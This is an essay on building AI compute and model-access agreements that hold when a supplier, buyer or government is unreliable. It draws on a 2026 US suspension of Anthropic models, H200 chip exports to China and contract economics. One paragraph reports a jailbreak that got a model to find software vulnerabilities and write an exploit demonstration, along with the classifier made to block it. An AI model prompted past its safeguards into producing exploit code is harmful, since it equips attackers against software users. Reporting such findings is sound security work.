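# Designing AI compute and access agreements that hold when one party is unreliable

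## What AI compute and access deals promise, and how they get broken

In an AI compute or access agreement, one party agrees to supply another with the means to build or use advanced artificial intelligence. Compute is computing capacity, mostly specialised AI chips in data centres, which developers use to train and run AI models. A supplier can sell the chips, rent out time on them, or sell access to a finished model that it runs on its own machines. Most of these deals cross a border, and the governments on both sides can intervene. The United States decides which foreign buyers may receive advanced American chips, and China decides which of those chips its companies may import. Both have changed their policies several times since 2025, and no court can order either government to continue a deal it no longer wants.

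The design problem is to write agreements that hold even when one party is unreliable. Contract economists, arms control negotiators and trade lawyers have worked on versions of this problem for decades. Their tools include delivery in instalments, escrow (a third party holds an asset and releases it under agreed rules) and pledged assets that a party forfeits if it defaults. Unreliability here refers to how a party behaves, and both suppliers and buyers have been unreliable.

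### The June 2026 suspension

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of one frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models available at the time. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners, with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. By the time it published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) the same day, the company had decided to switch both models off for all customers.

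In the letter, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "until further notice" Anthropic needed an individual licence before either model went to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person", and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. He gave no reason for the restriction, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report on the letter. He did cite laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. US law also treats giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States as a "deemed export", so the order could apply to a foreign engineer working in San Francisco.

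The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic shut off access for everyone because it had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, describes the order in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It warns that companies with Fable 5 built into their products could lose service even if all their staff were American.

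The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then ran the same exercise on weaker models, and every model it tried could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic has a stake in this result, but it also has some outside support. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, and government testers later agreed that the safeguards were very strong.

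On 18 June, six days into the suspension, four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick about the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They understood it to be an "is informed" letter, a notice by which the Commerce Department tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence, without changing the general rules. They asked for the order's factual basis, the criteria for lifting it, and the name of the person in the administration who would decide.

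On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to be supplied without a licence to entities listed in an annex, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. On 30 June he withdrew the controls, and users got the models back from 1 July. According to Lutnick's summary, Anthropic agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic also offered government evaluators early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but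 also refuses more harmless coding requests, so the product customers got back was slightly different.

Lutnick kept Commerce's power to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic fails to keep its commitments, or "should circumstances change". Nobody could ever show that circumstances had not changed, and Spencer Fane point out that the letter sets no criteria for reimposition and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic's commitments also cover models it has not yet built, while Commerce gave up only a restriction it had created 18 days earlier.

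There is a case for the government's side, since an official who believes a model will help attackers has to act within hours, and a month of hearings would defeat the purpose. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, and its complaint was about the lack of a transparent statutory process. But a defensible reason is little help to a foreign hospital or ministry that relies on the model. It still needs to know how long it will be without access and what would restore it, and in June nobody could answer either question.

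### What the deals trade, and who signs them

Chips, cloud capacity and model access differ most in what a buyer has left when supply stops. Much of the difference depends on who holds the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model. Companies that sell access to closed models keep the weights on servers they control and send customers only the answers.

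| What the buyer pays for | Where it sits | What the buyer has the day after a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The buyer's own data centre | The chips already delivered, but no replacements or later models |
| Cloud capacity | Someone else's data centre | Its own data and software, if it kept copies |
| Model access | Servers that hold the weights | Whatever the model had already produced |

A chip buyer can keep using its chips for years unless they can be disabled remotely, while a customer who buys model access can lose it in an evening. The supplier takes less risk by selling model access, because it can cut off access and restore it the next day, but it cannot take back chips it has shipped.

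The contracts are usually between companies. For example, Nvidia, the American designer of the leading AI chips, sells to a Chinese internet company, or a cloud firm in Singapore sells computing time to a customer in another country. None of these companies decides what may be exported. An export licence is a government's permission for an exporter to send a controlled product or technology to a foreign recipient, and it gives the buyer no guarantee. US regulations let the Commerce Department revise, suspend or revoke any licence without notice.

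Selling Nvidia's H200, a powerful processor for training and running AI models, to China depends on several companies and governments. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan. Eligible chips bound for China first enter the United States, where they incur a 25% tariff, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Nvidia and the customer must agree on a price, Washington must approve the customer, and Beijing must approve the import. Washington had approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Although neither seller nor buyer had broken the contract, around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

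States sign some deals directly, as the United States and the United Arab Emirates did over chips. This helps because the state that can stop delivery has made a commitment itself, but it can still change its own law soon afterward.

Cloud deals bring in yet another government. A data centre in Malaysia may run American chips for a Chinese customer, and in November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced controls on such arrangements. The bureau runs export controls for the Commerce Department, although its release says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains how the rule works. Exporters need a licence if they know that the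 chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H200 rates at roughly 15,800, so a cluster of about 760, small by current standards, reaches the threshold.

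The rule still applies after the chips are sold. It covers later changes of use and binds whoever holds the hardware, even if they were not party to the original transaction. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". An operator that signed a long lease in October on its lawyers' advice may find in November that it needs a foreign government's permission to honour the lease. Morrison Foerster call some of the bureau's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable, so the operator cannot be sure whether the rule changed its legal position or only stated what it already was.

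### Parties that calculate, parties that change, parties that cannot

Interruptions like these have different causes, and a clause that guards against one cause can be useless against another.

A calculating party breaks a deal when it gains more by breaking it than by keeping it, so the other side can forecast its conduct, even if that conduct is unwelcome. The US rule that opened H200 sales to China gives an open example from the supplier's side. Under the rule (Federal Register, 2026), a licence applicant must certify that US supply is sufficient and that the export would not delay any US customer's order. Chinese buyers therefore lose their place first when chips run short, which is when substitutes would be hardest to get. The US government broke no promise by writing this rule, and buyers who read it can plan for it.

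Buyers who deliberately break an agreement for gain usually do so by diversion, which means passing chips, or remote use of them, to someone the agreement excludes. Diversion is profitable because excluded customers will pay more than permitted ones. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*), but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. According to *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026), published a day earlier, Huang's defence to House investigators was that Nvidia had not known some chips had ended up in China.

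This is good evidence that diversion happens, since the seller had strong reason to deny it, but it does not establish how many chips were diverted or who sent them. Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese firms. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, but not that it did so.

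It has also been hard to tell diversion from ordinary business. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance that chips for Chinese-owned companies need a licence even when the company operates outside China (Quartz, 2026). The department described this as a restatement of rules from 2023. Some buyers may have exploited the ambiguity, and others may have misread the rules. Honest buyers are now affected too, because the November rule adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil on the ground that diversion is more likely there.

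An erratic partner is harder to plan around because its aims, government or judgement may change suddenly, so nobody can predict its conduct from its interests at signing. US policy on chip sales to China has looked erratic to buyers. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that Washington now required a licence for the H20, a chip the company had weakened to comply with earlier export limits. In July Nvidia said it had been assured that the licences would be granted. Later that year, after a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would allow sales of the far stronger H200, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case. AsiaOne's report attributes Trump's decision partly to months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, so someone else may be able to persuade him to reverse it.

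Controls on model weights also kept changing. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, initially those trained with 10^26 operations or more, according to a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule containing these controls, and in November 2026 it formally removed most of that rule, including the weights control. Between those two dates, however, the same administration imposed a worldwide licence requirement on two particular models in a letter of 12 June, ten days after an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. Nothing in published American policy the day before the letter would have warned a foreign buyer.

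Beijing's handling of the H200 is the nearest match among buyers. In July, months after the American approvals, a US commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as reported by Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. News came the same month that Beijing would permit limited purchases, and the first deliveries followed in August under case-by-case Chinese import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put each company's American allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, and the rest of the stock was waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the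 quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive at the time, did not explain why.

It is debatable whether Beijing was erratic. Analysts quoted by Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, saw a steady aim of self-sufficiency in chips throughout, with a few imports to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck". On that reading, China bought only what it needed for the moment, and a supplier who understood the policy could have forecast the whole sequence. I find no equally tidy account of the American reversals, but somebody inside the administration may have one. Whether a party seems erratic depends partly on how much the other side can see. An agreement that works only if its drafters have judged their partner correctly is therefore fragile.

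Some parties are willing to perform but unable to. No order barred Anthropic from serving Americans in June, but it stopped because it could not tell them apart from other users in the time it had. Buyers of the licensed H200s face a similar problem. Most of the chips must stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. A fine does not help a buyer in that position perform. It helps to check before signing that the power supply, or the system for verifying users, exists. Inability is also the most convenient excuse for a calculating party, so the check has to rest on something the other side can inspect.

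A single interruption can have more than one of these causes. In June, customers lost service because Commerce changed its policy overnight and because Anthropic could not verify nationality, which it needed to do to carry out the narrower order. A penalty clause against Anthropic would have penalized that inability without addressing the policy change. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, American customers would have kept both models, but foreign customers would still have lost them.

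### Why courts and treaties do not settle it

Courts handle disputes between companies tolerably well. The law firm Spencer Fane advises customers to write suspension clauses that grow stricter with time, first requiring notice and reduced fees, then help moving to another model, and finally giving the customer a right to terminate. The firm notes that the 18-day suspension fell between the short outages that service credits cover and the long ones that justify termination. Better drafting can close that gap and is worth doing, but it moves the loss from one company to another and does not restore access to the model. A supplier that suspends service because its own government ordered it to will often have a legal excuse anyway.

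Customers mostly have no legal recourse against the government. It signed no contract with them, foreign courts generally grant immunity to a state acting as a sovereign, and domestic courts tend to defer to the government on national security. Even a successful challenge would probably have taken longer than the suspension did.

Treaties bind states and can define in advance what counts as a breach. But a state can usually withdraw from a treaty, and trade agreements commonly let members do what they consider necessary for their security, which is how governments justify nearly every chip and model control. No international court can force a large power to deliver. In the summer, allies signaled that they wanted more control over their access to AI. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios for *Trump puts allies on notice* that partners should help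 set the standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". An executive at the AI company Cohere said governments were inclined to work with the American system where possible and build around it elsewhere, and several middle powers have plans to do so.

The remaining option is to design the deal so that each side prefers to continue it. Economists call an agreement self-enforcing when each party keeps it, without an outside enforcer, because it would lose more by breaking it. Drafters therefore have to find what each party stands to gain by breaking the deal at a given moment, and make sure that party would lose something larger. When Lutnick signed the suspension on 12 June, the Commerce Department had no deal with Anthropic's customers and no asset at stake with any of them, so the United States did not immediately bear the consequences of any trust it lost among its allies.

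## When keeping an agreement pays more than breaking it

In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Telser (1980) formalized the idea of a self-enforcing agreement with the rule that a party leaves if and only if it gains more now by leaving than the rest of the relationship is worth to it.

Firms rely on the value of future business to uphold their agreements more than their paperwork suggests. *Relational Incentive Contracts* (Malcomson, 2010), a survey of the economics, describes Stewart Macaulay's 1963 study of American firms, which ordered goods on forms whose printed terms contradicted those on the supplier's own forms. This worried lawyers, but purchasing agents carried on because the firms did so much business together that they expected to sort out any dispute. Future orders deter a supplier from cheating only if they are profitable. If competition has driven its profit to zero,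 it loses nothing when a customer leaves.

### The condition in symbols

Whether a party keeps a deal depends on four quantities. Its yearly gain from continuing, v, is how much better off it is each year with the deal than with its best alternative. The temptation, T, is the one-off gain from breaking the deal now. K is whatever the party forfeits by breaking it, such as a pledged asset. δ is the weight the party puts on next year relative to this year. If δ is 0.8, a dollar due next year is worth 80 cents today, and a dollar due the year after is worth 64 cents.

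A party that expects the deal to last can add up those later years. It values next year's gain at v × δ, the following year's at v × δ², and so on without end. Call the total S. If you take away the first term, what remains is the same series one year later, so S = v × δ + δ × S, which gives S = v × δ/(1−δ). A party that breaks the deal collects T but loses S and forfeits K. It therefore keeps the deal as long as

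T ≤ v × δ/(1−δ) + K

Malcomson derives a similar condition, without the pledge, for a buyer and a supplier who trade year after year. In that model, the supplier is more tempted to cheat when the buyer checks only some deliveries, because cheating may go unnoticed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for building the rules of an international agreement into AI chips, applies the same comparison to great powers. They have reason to stay in an agreement as long as the geopolitical advantage they expect from defecting is smaller than the security they expect to lose when the agreement collapses.

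Small changes in δ have large effects on the value of the future. With v at 1, that value is 2.3 when δ is 0.7, 4 when δ is 0.8 and 9 when δ is 0.9. A drafter may achieve more by making both sides confident that the deal will still exist in five years than by finding them a slightly better price.

### A notional deal

In a hypothetical deal, a supplier state licenses advanced chips to a buyer state whose data centres run on them. Each side gains $1 billion a year from continuing and has a discount factor δ of 0.8, so the deal's future gains are worth $1 billion × 0.8/0.2 = $4 billion to each.

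In a calm year, the supplier could gain 3 by breaking the deal, perhaps by giving the promised chips to its own companies, but it would lose 4, so it delivers. In a shock year, when a war threatens or domestic firms are desperate for chips, the gain from breaking the deal rises to 7. The supplier then breaks it unless K, the additional amount it would forfeit, is at least 3. The buyer could gain 3 by breaking the deal in any year, mostly by selling chips or computing time to customers the agreement excludes. It would also lose 4, so it complies.

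Now suppose that a shock comes one year in ten and that the supplier has pledged nothing. The buyer can work out that the supplier would break the agreement in a shock, so it expects a break with probability 0.1 each year. Because the buyer receives next year's gain only if the agreement survives, its effective δ falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Its future gains from the agreement are now worth 0.72/0.28 = 2.57, which is less than the 3 it could gain by cheating. The supplier's unreliability has removed the buyer's reason to comply, even though the buyer's yearly gain, patience and temptation to cheat are the same as before.

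| Who decides, and when | What the future is worth | Temptation | Result with no pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier, calm year | 4 | 3 | Keeps the deal |
| Supplier, shock year | 4 | 7 | Breaks it, unless K is at least 3 |
| Buyer that trusts the supplier | 4 | 3 | Keeps the deal |
| Buyer that expects a break one year in ten | 2.57 | 3 | Breaks it, unless K is at least 0.43 |

Once the buyer puts the yearly chance that the supplier will break the agreement above one in sixteen, it does better by diverting chips than by complying. Many buyers of American technology would have had that much doubt by the end of June 2026. A supplier that expects the buyer to divert chips no longer has a future worth 4 to protect, so it gives in to a temptation to cheat that it would otherwise have resisted, and both sides can end up cheating in a year when nothing has gone wrong.

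Doubt can have this effect even when access is never cut off. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of its GPS satellites until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe then built Galileo, Russia revived its GLONASS system and China built BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the possibility of denial was enough to make even close allies pay for a duplicate. GPS was free, and these states broke no promise by building their own systems, so the case supports only part of the argument. It does show governments spending heavily because they doubted a supplier that was still serving them.

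The two sides can also pay each other to stay in the agreement. Malcomson shows that when they can, only their combined gain matters, because the side with gain to spare can promise a bonus to the side tempted to leave. In the notional deal, future cooperation is worth 8 to the two sides combined, and their temptations to break the deal in a shock year total 10. A pledge of 2 would then be enough, compared with 3 without bonuses. The result holds only if neither party minds risk and the buyer has some way to pay the party that is tempted, which is awkward when that party is a government. The 25% tariff that Washington collects on H200 chips bound for China is perhaps the nearest real example, since the revenue stops when the sales do. But the money goes to the Treasury, and an official worried about Chinese military computing may give it little weight, so 3 is the safer figure to plan with.

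### What shortens the future

The sum of 4 assumes the deal has no end date. If both sides know the final date, neither has future benefits to lose in the last year, so each will cheat if cheating pays. Expecting that, neither has a reason to comply the year before, and the same logic applies to every earlier year. Even parties that don't reason that far ahead would eventually have too little left to lose. In the notional example, the future is worth 3.16 with seven years left but 2.95 with six, just under the calm-year temptation. A ten-year deal with no prospect of renewal would therefore be in trouble in its fourth year.

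People in laboratory experiments cheat less than this predicts. Malcomson describes an experiment by Martin Brown and colleagues in which participants traded with and without enforced terms. Without enforcement, participants performed far better in repeated dealings than in one-off trades, though not as well as when the experimenters enforced the terms. Performance stayed above the minimum even in the last round, when selfish players had no reason to exceed it. But these were individuals who traded for a few hours with partners who had been generous to them minutes earlier. A ministry that changes its staff every few years may behave differently.

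Drafters can avoid a fixed end by making renewal routine. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to restrain AI development as a game with review dates, does not solve the case of repeated renewals, but notes that they could make agreement easier because a longer future supports cooperation. In the notional deal, adding one year to the term every year would keep the remaining term at ten years and the future at about 3.6. That is enough for calm years if both sides expect the extensions to continue.

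Changes of government act much like an end date, because the people who decide may leave office before the benefits arrive. Suppose the notional supplier's government has a one-in-five chance of losing power each year and cares nothing for its successor. Its δ drops to 0.64 and the value of its future to 1.78, and it would break the deal even in calm years. *The Politics of FDI Expropriation* (Azzimonti, 2018) reaches the same conclusion for governments that can seize foreign investments, finding that the incentive to seize while in office grows as power changes hands more often. In that model, governments in divided societies seize too much even without political uncertainty, because rival groups draw on a common pool.

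Long tenure does not guarantee reliability, though. *Personalist Property* (2023), a draft study of autocracies between 1950 and 2010, uses 86 changes of leader that followed illness or accident, so their timing had little to do with the economy. Seizures of foreign investment became more likely during a transition only where the outgoing leader had ruled without colleagues strong enough to constrain them. While in office, such leaders were no more likely to seize assets than others. Their successors have no record of rewarding supporters and need to pay them quickly, which they can do with seized property. In the terms used here, T rises and δ falls at the same time. The study covers only autocracies, and seizures rather than interrupted supply, but it suggests that a strongman's good record is weak evidence of how the next leader will behave.

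An agreement suffers just as much when both sides expect the yearly gain to shrink. If v falls by a fifth every year, perhaps because the buyer is building its own chip industry, the future gains in this example are again worth 1.78. Suppliers to China face this problem if analysts are right that Beijing is importing chips only until its own are good enough.

### Contracts with gaps, and hold-up

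A partner can also exploit a deal without breaking it. Long-term contracts are always incomplete because nobody can specify what should happen in every future situation. Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel prize in economics for this work, developed the theory with Sanford Grossman in 1986 and with John Moore in 1990. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) illustrates the theory with the example of a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal.

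The contract requires pure coal but cannot list every impurity. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the one that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine and more expensive to burn, and the contract allows the mine to deliver it. The plant can ask for better coal, but the mine can charge a high price for it, because hauling coal from anywhere else would cost the plant even more. Using the other side's sunk investment to extract better terms in this way is called hold-up. The mine can do it because its owner has what Grossman and Hart called residual control rights, the right to decide everything the contract leaves open.

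The power plant's owners can anticipate this, so they may build halfway between several mines and pay more for transport. Much of the loss from hold-up therefore consists of good investments that nobody makes, and counting broken contracts would miss it.

A data centre that depends on one country's chips is in the same position as the power plant. Before the chips arrive, its owner has paid for the site, the building, the cooling and the power supply. McKinsey expects power, cooling and construction to take about 40% of AI infrastructure spending (Kshirsagar, *Lifespan of AI Chips*), and little of that earns anything until the computers are running. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a 100-megawatt American data centre would be worth roughly $10 billion over a twelve-year life, and that each year of delay would cost about $550 million of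 that. A supplier state that held up the last licence could therefore ask for concessions worth several hundred million dollars, and the owner would lose less by agreeing than by waiting a year.

The problem returns after the centre opens. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that owners replace chips and servers every three to six years, so a centre with a twelve-year life needs at least one more generation of equipment and perhaps three. A contract signed in 2026 can't specify which chip will be worth buying in 2032, or the security rules and list of forbidden customers that will come with it. Contract law can bind the chip company to a price and a delivery date, but the residual control rights belong to the government that controls export licences, which will decide those other terms without being a party to the contract.

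Woodward and Rogoyski describe how hold-up works when the supplier is a state. Such a state can restore access to some partners before others, as Washington did with its trusted-partner exemptions in June, and can ask for concessions in return, such as limits on working with Chinese technology. Microsoft set terms of this kind when it invested $1.5 billion in 2024 in G42, the main AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which had to give up its partnerships with Huawei and other Chinese firms. According to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, G42 got advanced Nvidia chips and OpenAI's models only after accepting such conditions, and many Gulf projects still need continued American approval. Saudi Arabia has so far avoided a similar break and keeps Huawei in its mobile network, so its position is more like that of the power plant built between the mines.

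Hart's first remedy is for the plant to buy the mine, which gives it the right to decide which coal to dig. Nobody can buy a government's licensing power, but a buyer state can own its chips rather than rent them. In Hart's theory, though, buying the mine gains the plant little if the mine's manager is indispensable, because the manager can then hold up the new owner. Similarly, a buyer that owns its chips may still depend on the seller for software updates, spare parts and engineers.

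Another remedy is payment in advance. If the contract can specify the investment, the mine can pay the plant at the start to locate next door, which in effect compensates the plant for the bargaining power it gives up. Similarly, a buyer state that agrees to drop a rival's equipment can ask for compensation before doing so, because its bargaining position will be weaker afterwards.

Venture capital offers a third approach. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg studied contracts between start-ups and their investors, and Hart reports that many of these contracts tie control to financial performance. If earnings or net worth fall below an agreed level, the investor may gain control of the board without having to prove that the founder broke a promise. A compute agreement could likewise transfer some right to the buyer whenever licensed deliveries stay below a set volume for, say, ninety days, whatever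 the reason. This would avoid arguments over whether the supplier was unwilling or unable to deliver.

### Whether dependence helps

The risk of hold-up seems to count against dependence, but the repeated-game condition seems to favour it, because a party with more to lose is more likely to comply. Economists have debated this for decades using the case of General Motors and Fisher Body. In 1919 GM gave Fisher a ten-year exclusive contract to supply car bodies at cost plus 17.6%. By 1924 GM was buying so many bodies that the margin had become a burden, and Fisher would not move its production of Buick bodies from Detroit to a site near GM's plant in Flint. GM then bought the company. On one reading, which other economists dispute, the plants GM wanted required too large an investment for an agreement that rested on goodwill.

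Malcomson finds that a larger investment of this kind makes an agreement harder to sustain only if it raises the cost of performing, makes quality harder to check, or gives the investor more to gain by walking out. A plant in Flint would have been further from other car makers, so Fisher would have had less to gain by leaving. But GM still had to get Fisher to build there, which depended on whether Fisher trusted GM to share the benefit.

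The same distinction applies to compute. Once G42 had given up its Chinese suppliers, it had more to lose by breaking with the United States, but Washington had little or nothing more to lose by breaking with G42, since the $1.5 billion at stake is Microsoft's. Dependence makes a party more reliable, but it also makes it easier for the other side to pressure it. If an agreement asks one party to give up its alternatives, the other party needs either a larger v or a K so that the condition holds for it too.

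### Building where the host can seize the plant

The positions reverse when a foreign company owns the data centre and the host state controls the land. Economists have studied this problem since the nationalisations of oil fields and mines in the 1970s. Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz (1984), in *A Theory of Expropriation and Deviations from Perfect Capital Mobility*, considered an investor that brings something the host cannot seize, such as managerial skill. If the host seizes the plant, it loses that skill and output drops. The investor therefore keeps the plant small enough that the host does better by leaving it alone. The host seizes nothing, but the investor builds less than it would if a court could protect the plant.

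*Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall, 1994) extended this to a relationship without end, in which a host that seizes the plant loses all future investment. The best agreement the two sides can sustain starts with little investment and lets it grow, while the host takes its share of the profit late rather than early. The promise of later payments deters seizure, so it has to be large before the amount at risk becomes large. In the notional deal, each side should therefore put at most 4 within the other's reach unless a pledge backs it, and less while trust is low.

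A data centre is a better prospect for a foreign investor than an oil field, because what the host can seize soon loses its value without new chips and support. Sources disagree on how soon. Kshirsagar puts the useful life of an AI chip at one to three years, partly on the word of an unnamed Google architect, and says that companies spread the cost over five or six. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told shareholders that the company's chips, servers and networking gear last five to six years. Amazon has an interest in the longer figure, because it makes yearly profits look better.

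How long chips last could decide whether a deal holds. Suppose a party could take chips that earn it 1 a year until they are worthless, with the first year undiscounted. At a discount factor δ of 0.8, chips with a three-year life would be worth 2.44 to it and chips with a six-year life 3.69. A party that trusts its partner values continuing the agreement at 4, so it would not take either. One that expects a break every ten years values continuing at 2.57, so it would take only the six-year chips. Shorter lives therefore make theft less attractive, but they also bring the next hold-up sooner, because an honest buyer has to return to the supplier more often.

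### Partners that do not weigh the penalty

This arithmetic applies only to parties that weigh K before they act. A leader who acts in anger, or within hours of an alarming report, may never consider K, and then its size makes no difference. Sometimes the person deciding has considered the cost but does not bear it, as with the Commerce Department in June. A penalty also has no effect on a party that is unable to perform. Finally, a large enough shock makes any fixed penalty too small. A K of 3 is enough to deter a breach when the temptation is 7, but not when it is 20.

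Drafters often cannot tell in advance whether a partner will weigh costs and benefits or act irrationally. They therefore need to consider whether each device in the agreement deters a calculating partner, caps the loss if the partner breaks the deal anyway, and compensates the injured side. Few devices do all three. A fine that the supplier pays to an international body may deter a breach, but it gives the buyer nothing. Insurance pays the buyer but does not reduce the supplier's incentive to break the deal. A buyer that never pays for more than one delivery in advance caps its loss even if the supplier acts irrationally, but it still has no chips when deliveries stop.

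The tests also affect one another, as the notional deal shows. Suppose that the supplier has pledged 3 but is erratic, and still breaks the deal one year in ten. The pledge has failed to deter. What happens next depends on who gets the money. Let C be the sum the buyer receives in the year of a break, and F the value of its future. Next year the deal survives with probability 0.9, in which case the buyer gains 1 and has the same future ahead of it again. Otherwise the deal ends and the buyer receives C. So

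F = 0.8 × [0.9 × (1 + F) + 0.1 × C]

which gives F = (0.72 + 0.08 × C)/0.28. If the forfeited 3 goes to a third party, C is zero, F is 2.57 as before, and the buyer cheats. If the buyer receives the 3, F rises to 3.43, which is more than its temptation, and it complies with an agreement whose other party is still unreliable. A payment of 1.5 would be just enough. There is also an upper limit. Above 5, the buyer would receive more from a break than from another year of the deal and everything after it, and would have a reason to provoke one.

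## Delivering in stages

Compensation helps a buyer after its partner breaks the deal, but a buyer can also limit its potential losses beforehand by dividing the exchange into tranches. These are instalments of delivery or payment that one side releases only when the other has met a stated condition. Tranches limit a party's exposure, which is what it would lose if its partner broke the deal at a given moment.

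The economist Thomas Schelling, in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), imagined two parties who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays first risks the other keeping its million, and both know this, so neither pays. If they split the sum into a hundred payments of $10,000, each risks only $10,000 at a time to test the other. After a few rounds, both can see that cheating would mean losing the rest of the bargain.

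Schelling applied the same idea to threats. A donor that can punish the misuse of aid only by ending the whole programme will seldom do so, because that hurts the donor too, and the recipient knows it. A threat to make a small cut for each small misuse is easier to believe. Likewise, a chip supplier whose only sanction is cancellation may overlook 200 missing chips, but one that can subtract them from the next shipment can respond the first time. Schelling also points out that a party facing one large penalty can break the rules in steps too small to trigger it, so the penalties have to be divided into steps as small as the violations.

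Delivering chips in tranches protects the buyer's money better than its supply, because in a shock year the supplier can withhold chips no matter how little the buyer has paid. Tranches also don't protect the buyer from being left with an empty data centre, unless the buyer builds one hall at a time and each hall can run on chips that have already arrived.

### The last instalment

The Red Cross bargain has the same weakness as any deal with a known end date. Whoever pays second can keep its last $10,000, and expecting this gives both parties less reason to make the earlier payments. Smaller payments reduce the possible loss, but the incentive to default remains.

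Suppose the notional chip deal lasts exactly four years and the buyer pays part of each year's price in advance. A supplier that keeps the money and sells the chips to someone else gains the amount prepaid. With the same yearly gain of 1 and δ of 0.8, a supplier that does this in the first year loses the gains from the remaining three years, worth 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95. It will deliver that year as long as the prepayment is no larger than 1.95.

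| Year | Years still to come | Most the buyer can leave exposed to the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

The other rows depend on the last one. If chips and money change hands at the same moment in year four, the supplier has nothing to steal, so it delivers, and that year's gain of 1 is secure. The prospect of that gain makes 0.80 safe in year three, and the combined gains from years three and four make 1.44 safe in year two.

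If the supplier insists on 1.2 in advance every year, it will deliver in the first two years, but in the third it will take the 1.2 and leave, because it has only 0.80 to lose. A buyer that expects this will refuse to prepay in year three. If the supplier won't deliver on other terms, year two becomes the last year, so the prepayment is unsafe there too, and the same reasoning then rules out year one. The buyer can prevent this by prepaying only 0.80 in the third year, with the other 0.40 due on delivery, and by paying everything on delivery in the fourth.

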